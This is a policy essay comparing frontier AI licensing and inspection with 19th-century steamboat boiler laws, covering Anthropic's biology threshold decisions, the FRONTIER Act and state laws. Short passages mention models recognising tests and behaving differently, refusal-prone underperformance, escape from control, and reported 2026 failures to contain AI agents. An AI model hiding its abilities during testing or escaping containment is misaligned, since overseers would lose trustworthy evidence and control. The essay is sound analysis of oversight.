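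*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's test results, reports that that assessment estimated AI was making Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. In September, Anthropic had decided that an earlier model was below its danger threshold, partly because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two figures may not measure the same thing. If they do, the estimate is worryingly close to a doubling, especially since the true figure could be 3. Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was also below the threshold.

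### A biology decision in September 2026

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes how the company decided whether the model was too close to being able to help make new biological weapons. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

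Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists otherwise needed to develop a new kind of weapon.

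Anthropic already treated its recent models as having reached CB-1, as a precaution, and did the same with this one. The harder question was CB-2. The automated tests gave these results, where a higher score means a more dangerous ability:

| Automated test | Relevant to | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's mark for a notable ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.80 |
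| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' safety checks | CB-1 | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 |
| Predicting how unfamiliar RNA sequences perform | CB-2 | Above the 90th percentile of human participants | 75th percentile |
| Predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised biology model used by itself | That model's score |

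Mythos 5.1 exceeded the mark on every test except the DNA test, which Anthropic no longer trusts and plans to drop. The comparison group for the RNA test was 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Exceeding both CB-2 marks did not mean the model had reached CB-2, because Anthropic regards these abilities as necessary but not sufficient for replacing an expert. The decision therefore depended mostly on what people found when they worked with the model.

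Experts in biology and chemistry tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0, and no expert in either field gave it 4.

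Another exercise came closer to the definition of CB-2. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. The biologist was an expert in plant disease on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. Graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

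The model seems to have made up for missing expertise, but there were only five teams, and expertise in plant disease does not make someone one of the world's leading specialists. Every team used the model, so the exercise could not measure how much difference it made.

Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. The model rarely had original ideas, went along with weak plans until someone challenged them, and sometimes misreported published research findings. It also presented guesses as firm estimates and drew up plans that ignored limits on space and staff. Catching these errors often took the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. Anthropic still applied tighter restrictions than CB-1 required. It had done the same for Mythos 5 in June, when it described the CB-2 decision as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

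The conclusion is reasonable, but the procedure did not specify in advance what result would have changed it. Mowshowitz made this criticism in November, after Anthropic reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2. He agreed with the decision but wanted to know how high a number would have crossed the threshold, and he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

The figures he quotes from the newer model's system card show the difficulty. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the less capable Opus 5.5. Yet no plan had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Neither the time estimate nor the feasibility score had a stated limit.

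The expert panels were also small. There were three chemistry experts, so replacing one could change the results considerably. Outside experts and firms contributed to the tests, but Anthropic decided what the results meant for its own product, which is a reason for independent review even when, as here, the decision looks right.

### What AI help was worth in a laboratory

A test score measures what a model can do, but a novice who wanted to make a weapon would still have to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured how much AI models helped novices with such work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that mimic the making of a virus, using a harmless one. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of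 mid-2025, without safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) finished the core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, though chance could explain that gap. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

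Models of that time already outscored experts on written biology tests, so the modest result is good evidence that these scores overstate the practical help a novice gets. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices could not always spot a wrong answer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

But the trial does not show that Mythos 5.1 is safe. It tested much older models, and its participants were novices, so it gives little evidence about whether a model can replace an expert on a well-funded team. It was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish, nearly three times the actual share. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

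A law could use a trial like this to set a pass mark, for example that a model may at most double a novice's chance of success. By a standard formula, the trial would need about 640 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. That is four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. It would also be slow. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By comparison, Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026.

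### Why a test can give the wrong answer

A boiler inspector controlled the pump and could raise the pressure to the level he wanted. An AI tester has to find the instructions, tools and computing time that bring out a model's full ability. Researchers call this elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a dangerous model look harmless. Refusals can hide a model's ability, so Anthropic ran many of its biology tests on a version trained to be helpful without the usual restraint. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

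A small budget has the same effect. In the RNA test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and a million tokens (short pieces of text). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a standard price of $40 for a million tokens of output from the next version, Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.1 was more expensive, but a million tokens from it probably cost far less than the time of the specialists it was competing with. A well-funded weapons programme would use more than a million tokens. When the company supplied eight earlier attempts and allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, the model improved on every measure.

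A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists this possibility among the limits of its argument. In the earlier example of 1,000 boilers, a pressure test caught 80 of the 100 weak ones, so about 2 percent of certified boilers were weak. If the boilers were AI models and half of the dangerous ones recognised the test and behaved well, the test would catch only 40, and about 6 percent of certified models would be dangerous.

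Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its records, testers had told Claude it was working in a simulation, so its conduct there is weaker evidence of what it would do if it believed the systems were real.

Some tests have become too easy to distinguish between models, a problem called saturation. On the virology questions, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55, all more than twice the experts' average. On an older version of the same test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, so changing the test's software affected the scores as much as changing the model. Anthropic has stopped running some of its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models beat the best human scores.

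A developer can change a model or its safeguards after an inspection. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they intercepted about 85 percent fewer biology requests. That probably helped many legitimate researchers, but it also made any earlier test of those safeguards out of date. A certificate would need to specify the model's version, its safeguards, the tools it can use and who has access to it, and a change to any of these could require a new test.

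### Pass marks and reasoned opinions

Security protections, record-keeping and the conditions of dangerous tests, such as keeping the model off the internet, could have pass marks now, because an inspector can check whether each is in place and working. Safeguards could also have a pass mark, which would limit how many attacks from a secret, regularly updated set succeed and how many harmless requests the safeguards block. This would be a minimum standard, since passing would not prove that the safeguards would stop a new attack.

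Capability scores can support a different kind of rule, in which a high score triggers extra precautions but a low score does not prove a model safe. For example, a model that beats the experts' average on virology questions could automatically need strong biology safeguards. The novice trial suggests that this rule would sometimes be too cautious, but unnecessary safeguards would mostly inconvenience researchers. Clearing a model on a low score could be disastrous if the testers had failed to bring out its full ability.

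An inspector can offer only a reasoned opinion on CB-2, a model's tendencies and the safety case as a whole. The same is true of whether AI is dangerously speeding up AI research, at least until developers and evaluators agree on how to measure it. These opinions would be more useful if the inspector had the same evidence as the developer and stated before the tests which results would count against the model.

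## Who would license a frontier model, and with what power to stop it

An inspector who finds a model dangerous can prevent harm only if somebody has the power to keep it off the market. The steamboat inspectors of 1852 had that power, because a boat that failed inspection could not lawfully carry passengers. No American law requires developers to pass an inspection before releasing a frontier model, but in June 2026 the federal government forced a company to withdraw two frontier models.

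The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The bill would have the Commerce Department license private organisations, called verifiers here, to assess the largest developers. The table compares the bill and the rules in force in late 2026 with the 1852 act.

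| Feature | 1852 inspectorate | AI rules in force | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President and Senate chose the supervisors; a judge, a customs collector and a supervisor chose local inspectors | Illinois requires an independent auditor | Commerce licenses verifiers; the developer picks one |
| Pay | Treasury salaries, partly funded by owners' fees | No public inspectors in the state laws | The developer hires the verifier |
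| Standard | Fixed pressure limits, plus the inspector's judgment | Mostly the developer's own published framework | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Power to refuse | No certificate, no passengers | None in the three states; the EU can seek a withdrawal | No permission needed, but Commerce can suspend a model |
| Repeat visits | Yearly test and unannounced visits | Audits in Illinois | A report at least every six months |
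| Publication | Certificate on display aboard | State-required reports are public; the federal testing framework is secret | Redacted reports and final orders |
| Staff licences | Engineers and pilots | None | None |
| Appeal | Local board, then supervising inspector | Ordinary courts | Commerce hearing, then a federal court |
| Exemptions | Freight boats, ferries, tugs | Smaller developers, from most duties | Verification only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |

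### Disclosure in three states and Europe

California passed the first American law written for frontier developers, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, and the legislature then rewrote it to match California's law more closely. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes it as closely mirroring the other two.

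All three states require large developers to write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Developers must also publish reports on new models and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York adds an oversight office, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Illinois adds a compulsory audit by an independent third party, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* identifies as the main way the Illinois law goes further.

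These laws make it harder for a developer to ignore its own promises. But the developer chooses those promises, so a company with a weak framework can still pass its audit. None of the three laws appears to let an official refuse a release. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would forbid a large developer to use or deploy a model that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk". But the developer would make the first judgment of that risk, and no official would examine the model beforehand.

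The European Union's AI Act is stronger on paper. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a provider that refuses.

However, the Commission can hardly act on an incident it never hears about. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reporting duty depends on how one reads a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

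### The June withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a review of up to 30 days focused on hacking ability and other national-security concerns. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

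Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing statutory power over exports. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The order came in a private letter. ChinaTalk explains that export rules can treat giving a foreigner in the United States access to a technology as an export. A company that serves the public online cannot easily check every customer's nationality, which is probably why the ban on foreigners in effect banned public release.

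Two weeks after the first letter, Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats this reversal as typical of a volatile policy. By 30 June, OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved the broad launch on 8 July, according to Axios.

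Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, and argues this more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In his view, no single step amounted to licensing, but a "voluntary" request was hard for OpenAI to refuse because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

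The description is almost literally true of Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter that restored the partners' access, under which "a license will no longer be required" to share the model with them. The description fits OpenAI less exactly, because no law prohibited the release of GPT-5.6.

The system lacked a standard. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that even the administration didn't know what a developer had to do to win approval. By contrast, a steamboat owner in 1853 could read the test pressure for his boiler in the 1852 act.

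### An order to stop

The FRONTIER Act would replace these improvised measures with a procedure. Developers would not need approval to release a model, but larger developers would have to register. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to cause the harm by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

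In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before making a full finding, and without warning if there was no time to give one. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. The Secretary could then issue a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. Anyone who broke an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for doing so wilfully.

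Under the bill, the developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. But no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and a similar order under the bill could start and end without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it.

The power is also broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of the listed harms. A Secretary could argue that a model presents such a risk today even if the disaster might be years away. That reading would help an official act on the uncertain evidence that current tests produce, but it would also make an unjustified order harder to overturn.

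The procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could not cite such a risk to justify another letter like the one in June, but it could probably still use export controls for a different reason, such as keeping technology from China.

Senate negotiators were drafting a rival bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and let the government block the release of some unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have. One of them, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, insisted that developers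 work with government experts to verify and test their models.

Anthropic has lobbied for its own bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which cites Politico, the government could block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Because the test is based on risk, officials could act before any harm occurred.

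The threshold is still high by steamboat standards. Captain Haldeman's 1850 figures average 20 casualties per explosion, so an inspector bound by such a rule could not have condemned most of the boilers that burst. A model that seemed likely to cause accidents injuring 40 people each might also fall below the threshold, however many accidents there were.

### Whom the verifier works for

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the proposed fixes were good enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an accident.

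The developer would hire the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) lists "illusions of independence" among its objections to private verification. Suppose that five verifiers hold licences and four of them would fail a doubtful model. A developer free to choose would look for the fifth. If an official picked the verifier at random, the model would pass only one time in five. Under the 1838 steamboat act, an owner could likewise look for a lenient inspector.

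The bill has some protection against this. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. It has good reason to report problems, because it can lose its licence if a model it passed turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer ignored it.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would free licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A steamboat inspector who deliberately gave a false certificate could go to prison. The bill forbids verifiers to mislead the government but sets no fine or prison term of its own, although the general law against false statements to federal officials might apply.

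*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, deals with the conflict more directly. The government would do the main inspections itself and supervise private verifiers, and in the final phase it would assign one verifier to each type of risk. This design is better because a verifier would not lose its next job by failing a model. It is also closer to what Congress did in 1852, when it stopped steamboat owners from choosing their inspectors.

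Assigning inspectors to developers would not remove every form of capture, because a frontier developer would also like to hire the people qualified to inspect it, whether they work for a verifier or for the government. A waiting period before inspectors could join a company they had inspected would reduce the temptation to go easy on a possible future employer, but would also make inspectors harder to recruit.

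### What a passing grade would mean

Ball wants auditors to begin by checking whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. He accepts the objection that this lets companies write their own rules. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the leading developers are best placed to try, and that auditors working inside the companies would soon learn enough to improve on it. This is a reasonable starting point, but it gives a developer little reason to write a demanding framework.

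The FRONTIER Act goes further. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate as well as whether it had followed them.

However, its test of adequacy has a serious flaw, because precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier trillion-dollar example, a model caused $1 billion a year in expected harm, and a $200 million precaution would have halved it. If the model brought $5 billion a year in benefits, it would pass without the precaution, even though the precaution would save more than it cost. By the same test, an inspector could have passed a weak boiler because the boat ran on a valuable route. A better test would also require every precaution that saves more than it costs.

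Ball also proposes inspecting the company as a whole instead of approving models one by one. He argues that developers make many models and that future ones may change daily or differ for each user. Some dangers also arise from models that a company uses only internally. An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already found serious objections to both usual approaches, regulating models and regulating their uses. The FRONTIER Act partly follows Ball's approach, since its verifiers would examine a developer's governance and internal use of AI.

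None of these plans would license a developer's staff. Steamboat engineers had to point out their own boat's defects to the inspectors or lose their licences. A similar rule for the few people who approve a model's release would give them a personal reason to disclose a bad test result, though they might still fear losing their jobs for doing so.

### Finding enough experts

Ball's main argument for private verifiers is that government cannot hire the right people, who can earn far more than federal pay scales allow and who need large amounts of computing power at short notice. He also points to recent failures at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. Officials fired its new director within days, and its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order during much of the crisis over Mythos.

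Low pay was a problem for the steamboat inspectorate too, but Congress can raise it, and several federal financial regulators already pay more than the ordinary federal scale. If an agency employed 100 specialists at $1 million each, and three developers split the cost equally through fees, each would pay about $33 million a year. That is 1 percent of the annual AI spending of a company that just meets the bill's threshold of $10 billion over three years.

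Private organisations could probably hire faster, and several already test frontier models. But they would draw on the same small group of experts, so licensing ten verifiers would not create ten times as many inspectors. The government would also still need its own expertise, because officials at Commerce would have to judge the verifiers' methods, and the Secretary would have to decide within days whether a warning justified shutting down a model.

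Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes starting with government inspection and handing work to approved private bodies only as a healthy market for private inspection develops. The government would keep the authority to act whenever the private inspectors failed. The plan's weakness is that it needs government experts at the start, when they are scarcest.

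### Delay and smaller competitors

Developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up. If rivals needed four months, a 30-day review would take about a quarter of that time. Reviewing each of Anthropic's three 2026 versions of Mythos would have taken 90 days in all.

Ball adds that delay can make models less safe, because developers learn from real use which safeguards work. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5, whose biology safeguards it relaxed after release, partly supports him. His argument is a good one for releasing a model cautiously, but it does not apply to a model whose first serious misuse could be a catastrophe.

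The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the delay by letting developers release models while verifiers assess them. But a verifier might discover a danger after millions of people have started using the model. If the developer has published the weights, an order to stop would come too late, since nobody could recover the copies. Review before release is therefore more valuable for models that anyone can download than for models that a developer can switch off.

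Another objection is that approval rules protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long waits. Lyons (2026) warns in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that compulsory government vetting would harm innovation and competition while doing little for security. The FRONTIER Act addresses the competition concern by requiring licensed verifiers only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a new company would not have to hire one until it was very large.

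That exemption may let dangerous models through. A company with $4 billion in revenue could train a model as capable as those of the leading companies and need only a yearly audit against its own framework, though Commerce could still issue an emergency order. The bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and it lets officials raise that figure but not lower it. The computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a growing number of dangerous models could fall below the threshold. A similar gap in the steamboat laws left out freight boats until 1871.

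### Secrecy and political pressure

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

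Some secrecy is necessary. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and publishing a method of attack might help criminals. But neither reason justifies hiding which models the rules cover, what a developer must show or who makes the decision.

Secret rules also make political abuse easier. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that can block a developer's revenue could extract concessions, including limits on speech. Conner gives the example of an official who secretly lets only one political party use a new model before an election. He still wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

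Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to give written reasons for an order, notify congressional committees within three days and publish final orders. But the public might never see a provisional order, and the Secretary, a political appointee, would make the decision alone. The Secretary would have to consult the official in charge of AI security, but would also appoint that official and would not have to follow the advice. The 1852 steamboat act, by contrast, split the choice of local inspectors among three officials. Requiring a judge's approval within a few days of a provisional order would give developers comparable protection without much delay.

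### What federal preemption would displace

State AI laws reach much further than the early state boiler laws, which applied only within each state's borders. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would make the laws of three large states a national rule in practice. OpenAI has endorsed this arrangement, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState.

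The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. These subjects make up most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It is unclear whether the word "new" would spare laws that states had already passed.

Federal duties would replace much of what the states lost. Large developers would have to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year, and all frontier developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. State attorneys general could receive the reports and sue to enforce the federal rules. States could not write stricter rules, but they could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. A strict-liability law like the ARCH Act would probably survive, because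 it concerns payment for harm rather than disclosure, audits or reporting.

The bill's timing could leave a gap in inspection. It does not delay preemption, so the states could lose their powers as soon as it passed. Developers would have a year to publish frameworks and arrange their first federal audits. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after Commerce licensed the first one. Even if Commerce issued that licence on the day it finished the rules, compulsory verification might not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law. By comparison, the main rules of the 1852 act took effect on the western rivers after four months.

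The Senate draft would override state AI laws too. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have federal law preempt state law only for the specific functions that a strong federal system took over. Congress could apply that principle to the FRONTIER Act by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was working. Illinois's audits, for instance, would continue until the first federal audits were finished.

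## Where the comparison with steamboats fails

In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a note in the Washington University Law Review, Lindsey (2026) uses the steamboat acts to criticise SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models assess the risk of catastrophe and keep the ability to shut a model down. Lindsey groups the steamboat acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871 with the federal food and drug laws of 1906, as regulation that failed to prevent harm. This description is fair to the 1838 act but not to the 1852 act, since explosions fell sharply after the latter.

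### Three acts and their lessons

In Lindsey's account, the 1838 act failed because it was vague and left each inspector to decide what was safe. The 1852 act added the missing detail, but local officials enforced it without a central body above them. The *Sultana* disaster of 1865 exposed this weakness, and Congress corrected it in 1871 by creating a national inspection service. Lindsey concludes that AI laws should be specific and cover how people use AI as well as how companies build it, and that one expert national body should enforce them. Lawmakers should also revise the rules regularly and protect the regulator from industry influence.

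Most of these recommendations are sensible, but the history behind them needs correcting. Lindsey concedes that the 1852 act "undoubtedly helped the industry to become safer", and suggests in a footnote that the 1838 act may have succeeded too, since its title promised only "better" security. However, Lindsey's note gives no accident rates, so it omits the sharp fall in 1853. Its main evidence of failure is the *Sultana*, a single wartime disaster.

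The 1852 system also had a central body, the board of supervising inspectors, though no chief inspector headed it until 1871. Bernhardt gives an example of the Treasury's loose control over the supervising inspectors. In 1859 Charles Ross, the supervising inspector at St Louis, called the Evans safety guards an unnecessary expense and expected his colleagues to abolish them. Treasury Secretary Howell Cobb replied that there would be "anarchy instead of regular government" if officials enforced only the laws they found expedient.

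Cobb's complaint supports Lindsey's point about weak central control. But the guards that the Treasury wanted on every boat apparently did not work well, so Ross was probably right about them. A central authority can make bad rules uniform as well as good ones. The national service also failed to prevent the 1904 fire on the *General Slocum* in New York, which killed more than 1,000 people weeks after federal inspectors had passed the ship.

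Lindsey also suggests that Congress rushed the 1852 act through, 33 days after the *Henry Clay* disaster on the Hudson. But according to Bernhardt, Congress had started redrafting the law in 1850, and western engineers sent delegates to Washington to discuss it. Two of them, Benjamin Crawford and Alfred Guthrie, became supervising inspectors. This history supports Lindsey's call for technical expertise better than a hastily passed law would.

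Lindsey's comparison of SB 1047 to the vague 1838 act is also doubtful. The bill left technical details to a state agency, while the 1838 act gave no agency that job. In this respect SB 1047 was closer to the 1852 act, which let the supervising inspectors add rules as they gained experience.

Even an accurate history of the steamboat acts is an imperfect guide to AI. The table lists the main differences and how each affects the case for liability and for inspection.

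| Steamboats | Frontier AI | Case for liability | Case for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions every year | A catastrophe may come first | Weaker | Weaker |
| Limited death toll | No clear limit | Weaker | Stronger, but inspection has to work better |
| Boats called at known ports | Models can be copied or run abroad | Weaker | Much weaker after copying |
| Stable design | Frequent new models | Weaker for negligence | Weaker for fixed standards |
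| Careless users | Some malicious users | Weaker | Weaker |
| No foreign rivals on the rivers | Governments compete | Somewhat weaker | Somewhat weaker |
| Many small owners | A few developers | Stronger | Stronger |
| Owners often unable to pay | Developers can pay billions | Stronger | Stronger, since fees can fund it |
| Explosions destroyed evidence | Computers can record use | Stronger | Stronger |

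### Learning from accidents

Data from Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 explosions on the western rivers from 1825 through 1852. Lawmakers learned from them where boats exploded, what the crew had been doing and whether a new law was helping. A single year of data after the 1852 act was enough to suggest an improvement.

Rare catastrophes provide no such feedback. Suppose that inspection halves a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of an AI catastrophe. The chance of getting through 50 years without one rises only from about 95 percent to 97.5 percent, so regulators would probably see no catastrophe whether or not the inspections worked. This weakens both inspection and liability, because inspectors cannot correct their rules by counting disasters, and a developer may face no lawsuits that would lead it to change course before the catastrophe.

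This difference also limits the opposite lesson that Frazier draws from steamboats in *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation* (2026). He argues that the United States has done best when it let a technology spread, responded to proven harms with rules it could measure and revise, and then extended the successful rules nationally. He notes that the price of carrying 100 pounds of freight upstream from New Orleans to Louisville fell from $5 in 1815 to 25 cents in 1860.

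Cheap transport was a great benefit, and Frazier is right that early rules can be badly designed. But traffic on the western rivers also grew by 36 percent between 1852 and 1860, under much stricter inspection. His approach suits harms that are small enough to survive and frequent enough to study. It is poorly suited to an engineered epidemic, which could itself be the first proof of harm.

AI has had some warning accidents. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed, within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, serious failures to contain AI agents. Such incidents can help regulators improve rules on isolating and monitoring agents, but they show much less about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

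The size of the worst accident matters, as well as how often accidents happen. A boiler could kill only the people within reach of the explosion, or of the fire and water that followed. Even the *Sultana* explosion killed fewer than 2,000. An epidemic caused by AI could keep spreading long after the first mistake, and no developer could pay for the largest AI harms. That weakens liability and makes inspection more important, because inspection does not depend on a company's wealth.

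AI inspection would also have to reduce risk by more than steamboat inspection did. The 1852 act was a success even though 47 boats exploded on the western rivers in the following eight years. If AI inspection were equally effective, it would cut a hypothetical 10 percent chance of catastrophe over a decade by 65 percent, to 3.5 percent. That would be a great improvement, but the remaining risk would still be far too high for most people to accept.

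### Ports, copies and new designs

A small staff could enforce steamboat law because it knew where the boats would be. A steamboat had to stop at a wharf to earn money, and officials could hold up its customs papers there. In 1837 President Van Buren proposed attaching safety rules to those papers. By Bernhardt's count, only 45 customs officials worked on the western rivers in 1854, against 2,621 in the eastern districts.

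An inspector can likewise find a frontier developer's offices and data centres. But a model's weights are a file that people can copy, and once the developer publishes them, no official can recall the copies. This weakens inspection after release far more than inspection before it.

Liability remains more useful after a model is published, because the developer still exists and may still have money to pay damages. The ARCH Act, for example, would keep developers liable for some harm from downloaded models for five years. But a victim may be unable to identify whoever removed a model's safeguards, or to collect damages from a foreign developer with no American assets.

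Bernhardt notes that no state could easily enforce its own early boiler laws, because a boat on the lower Mississippi could pass through ten states. Congress could solve that problem with a national law. No legislature has comparable authority over AI developers in every country, so governments would have to cooperate.

A settled design also made steamboats easier to regulate. According to Langlois and colleagues, the western steamboat engine had reached its essential form by the end of the 1830s. Congress could therefore base its 1852 standard on the typical boiler. Builders later added power, but inspectors could keep using the same basic test.

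AI rules can become outdated within a year or two. SB 1047 covered models only if they took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Lindsey cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would have dropped below $100 million in less than a year and a half, and the law would no longer have covered the cheapest models of that size. From 2027, officials could have changed the computing threshold but not lowered the $100 million one.

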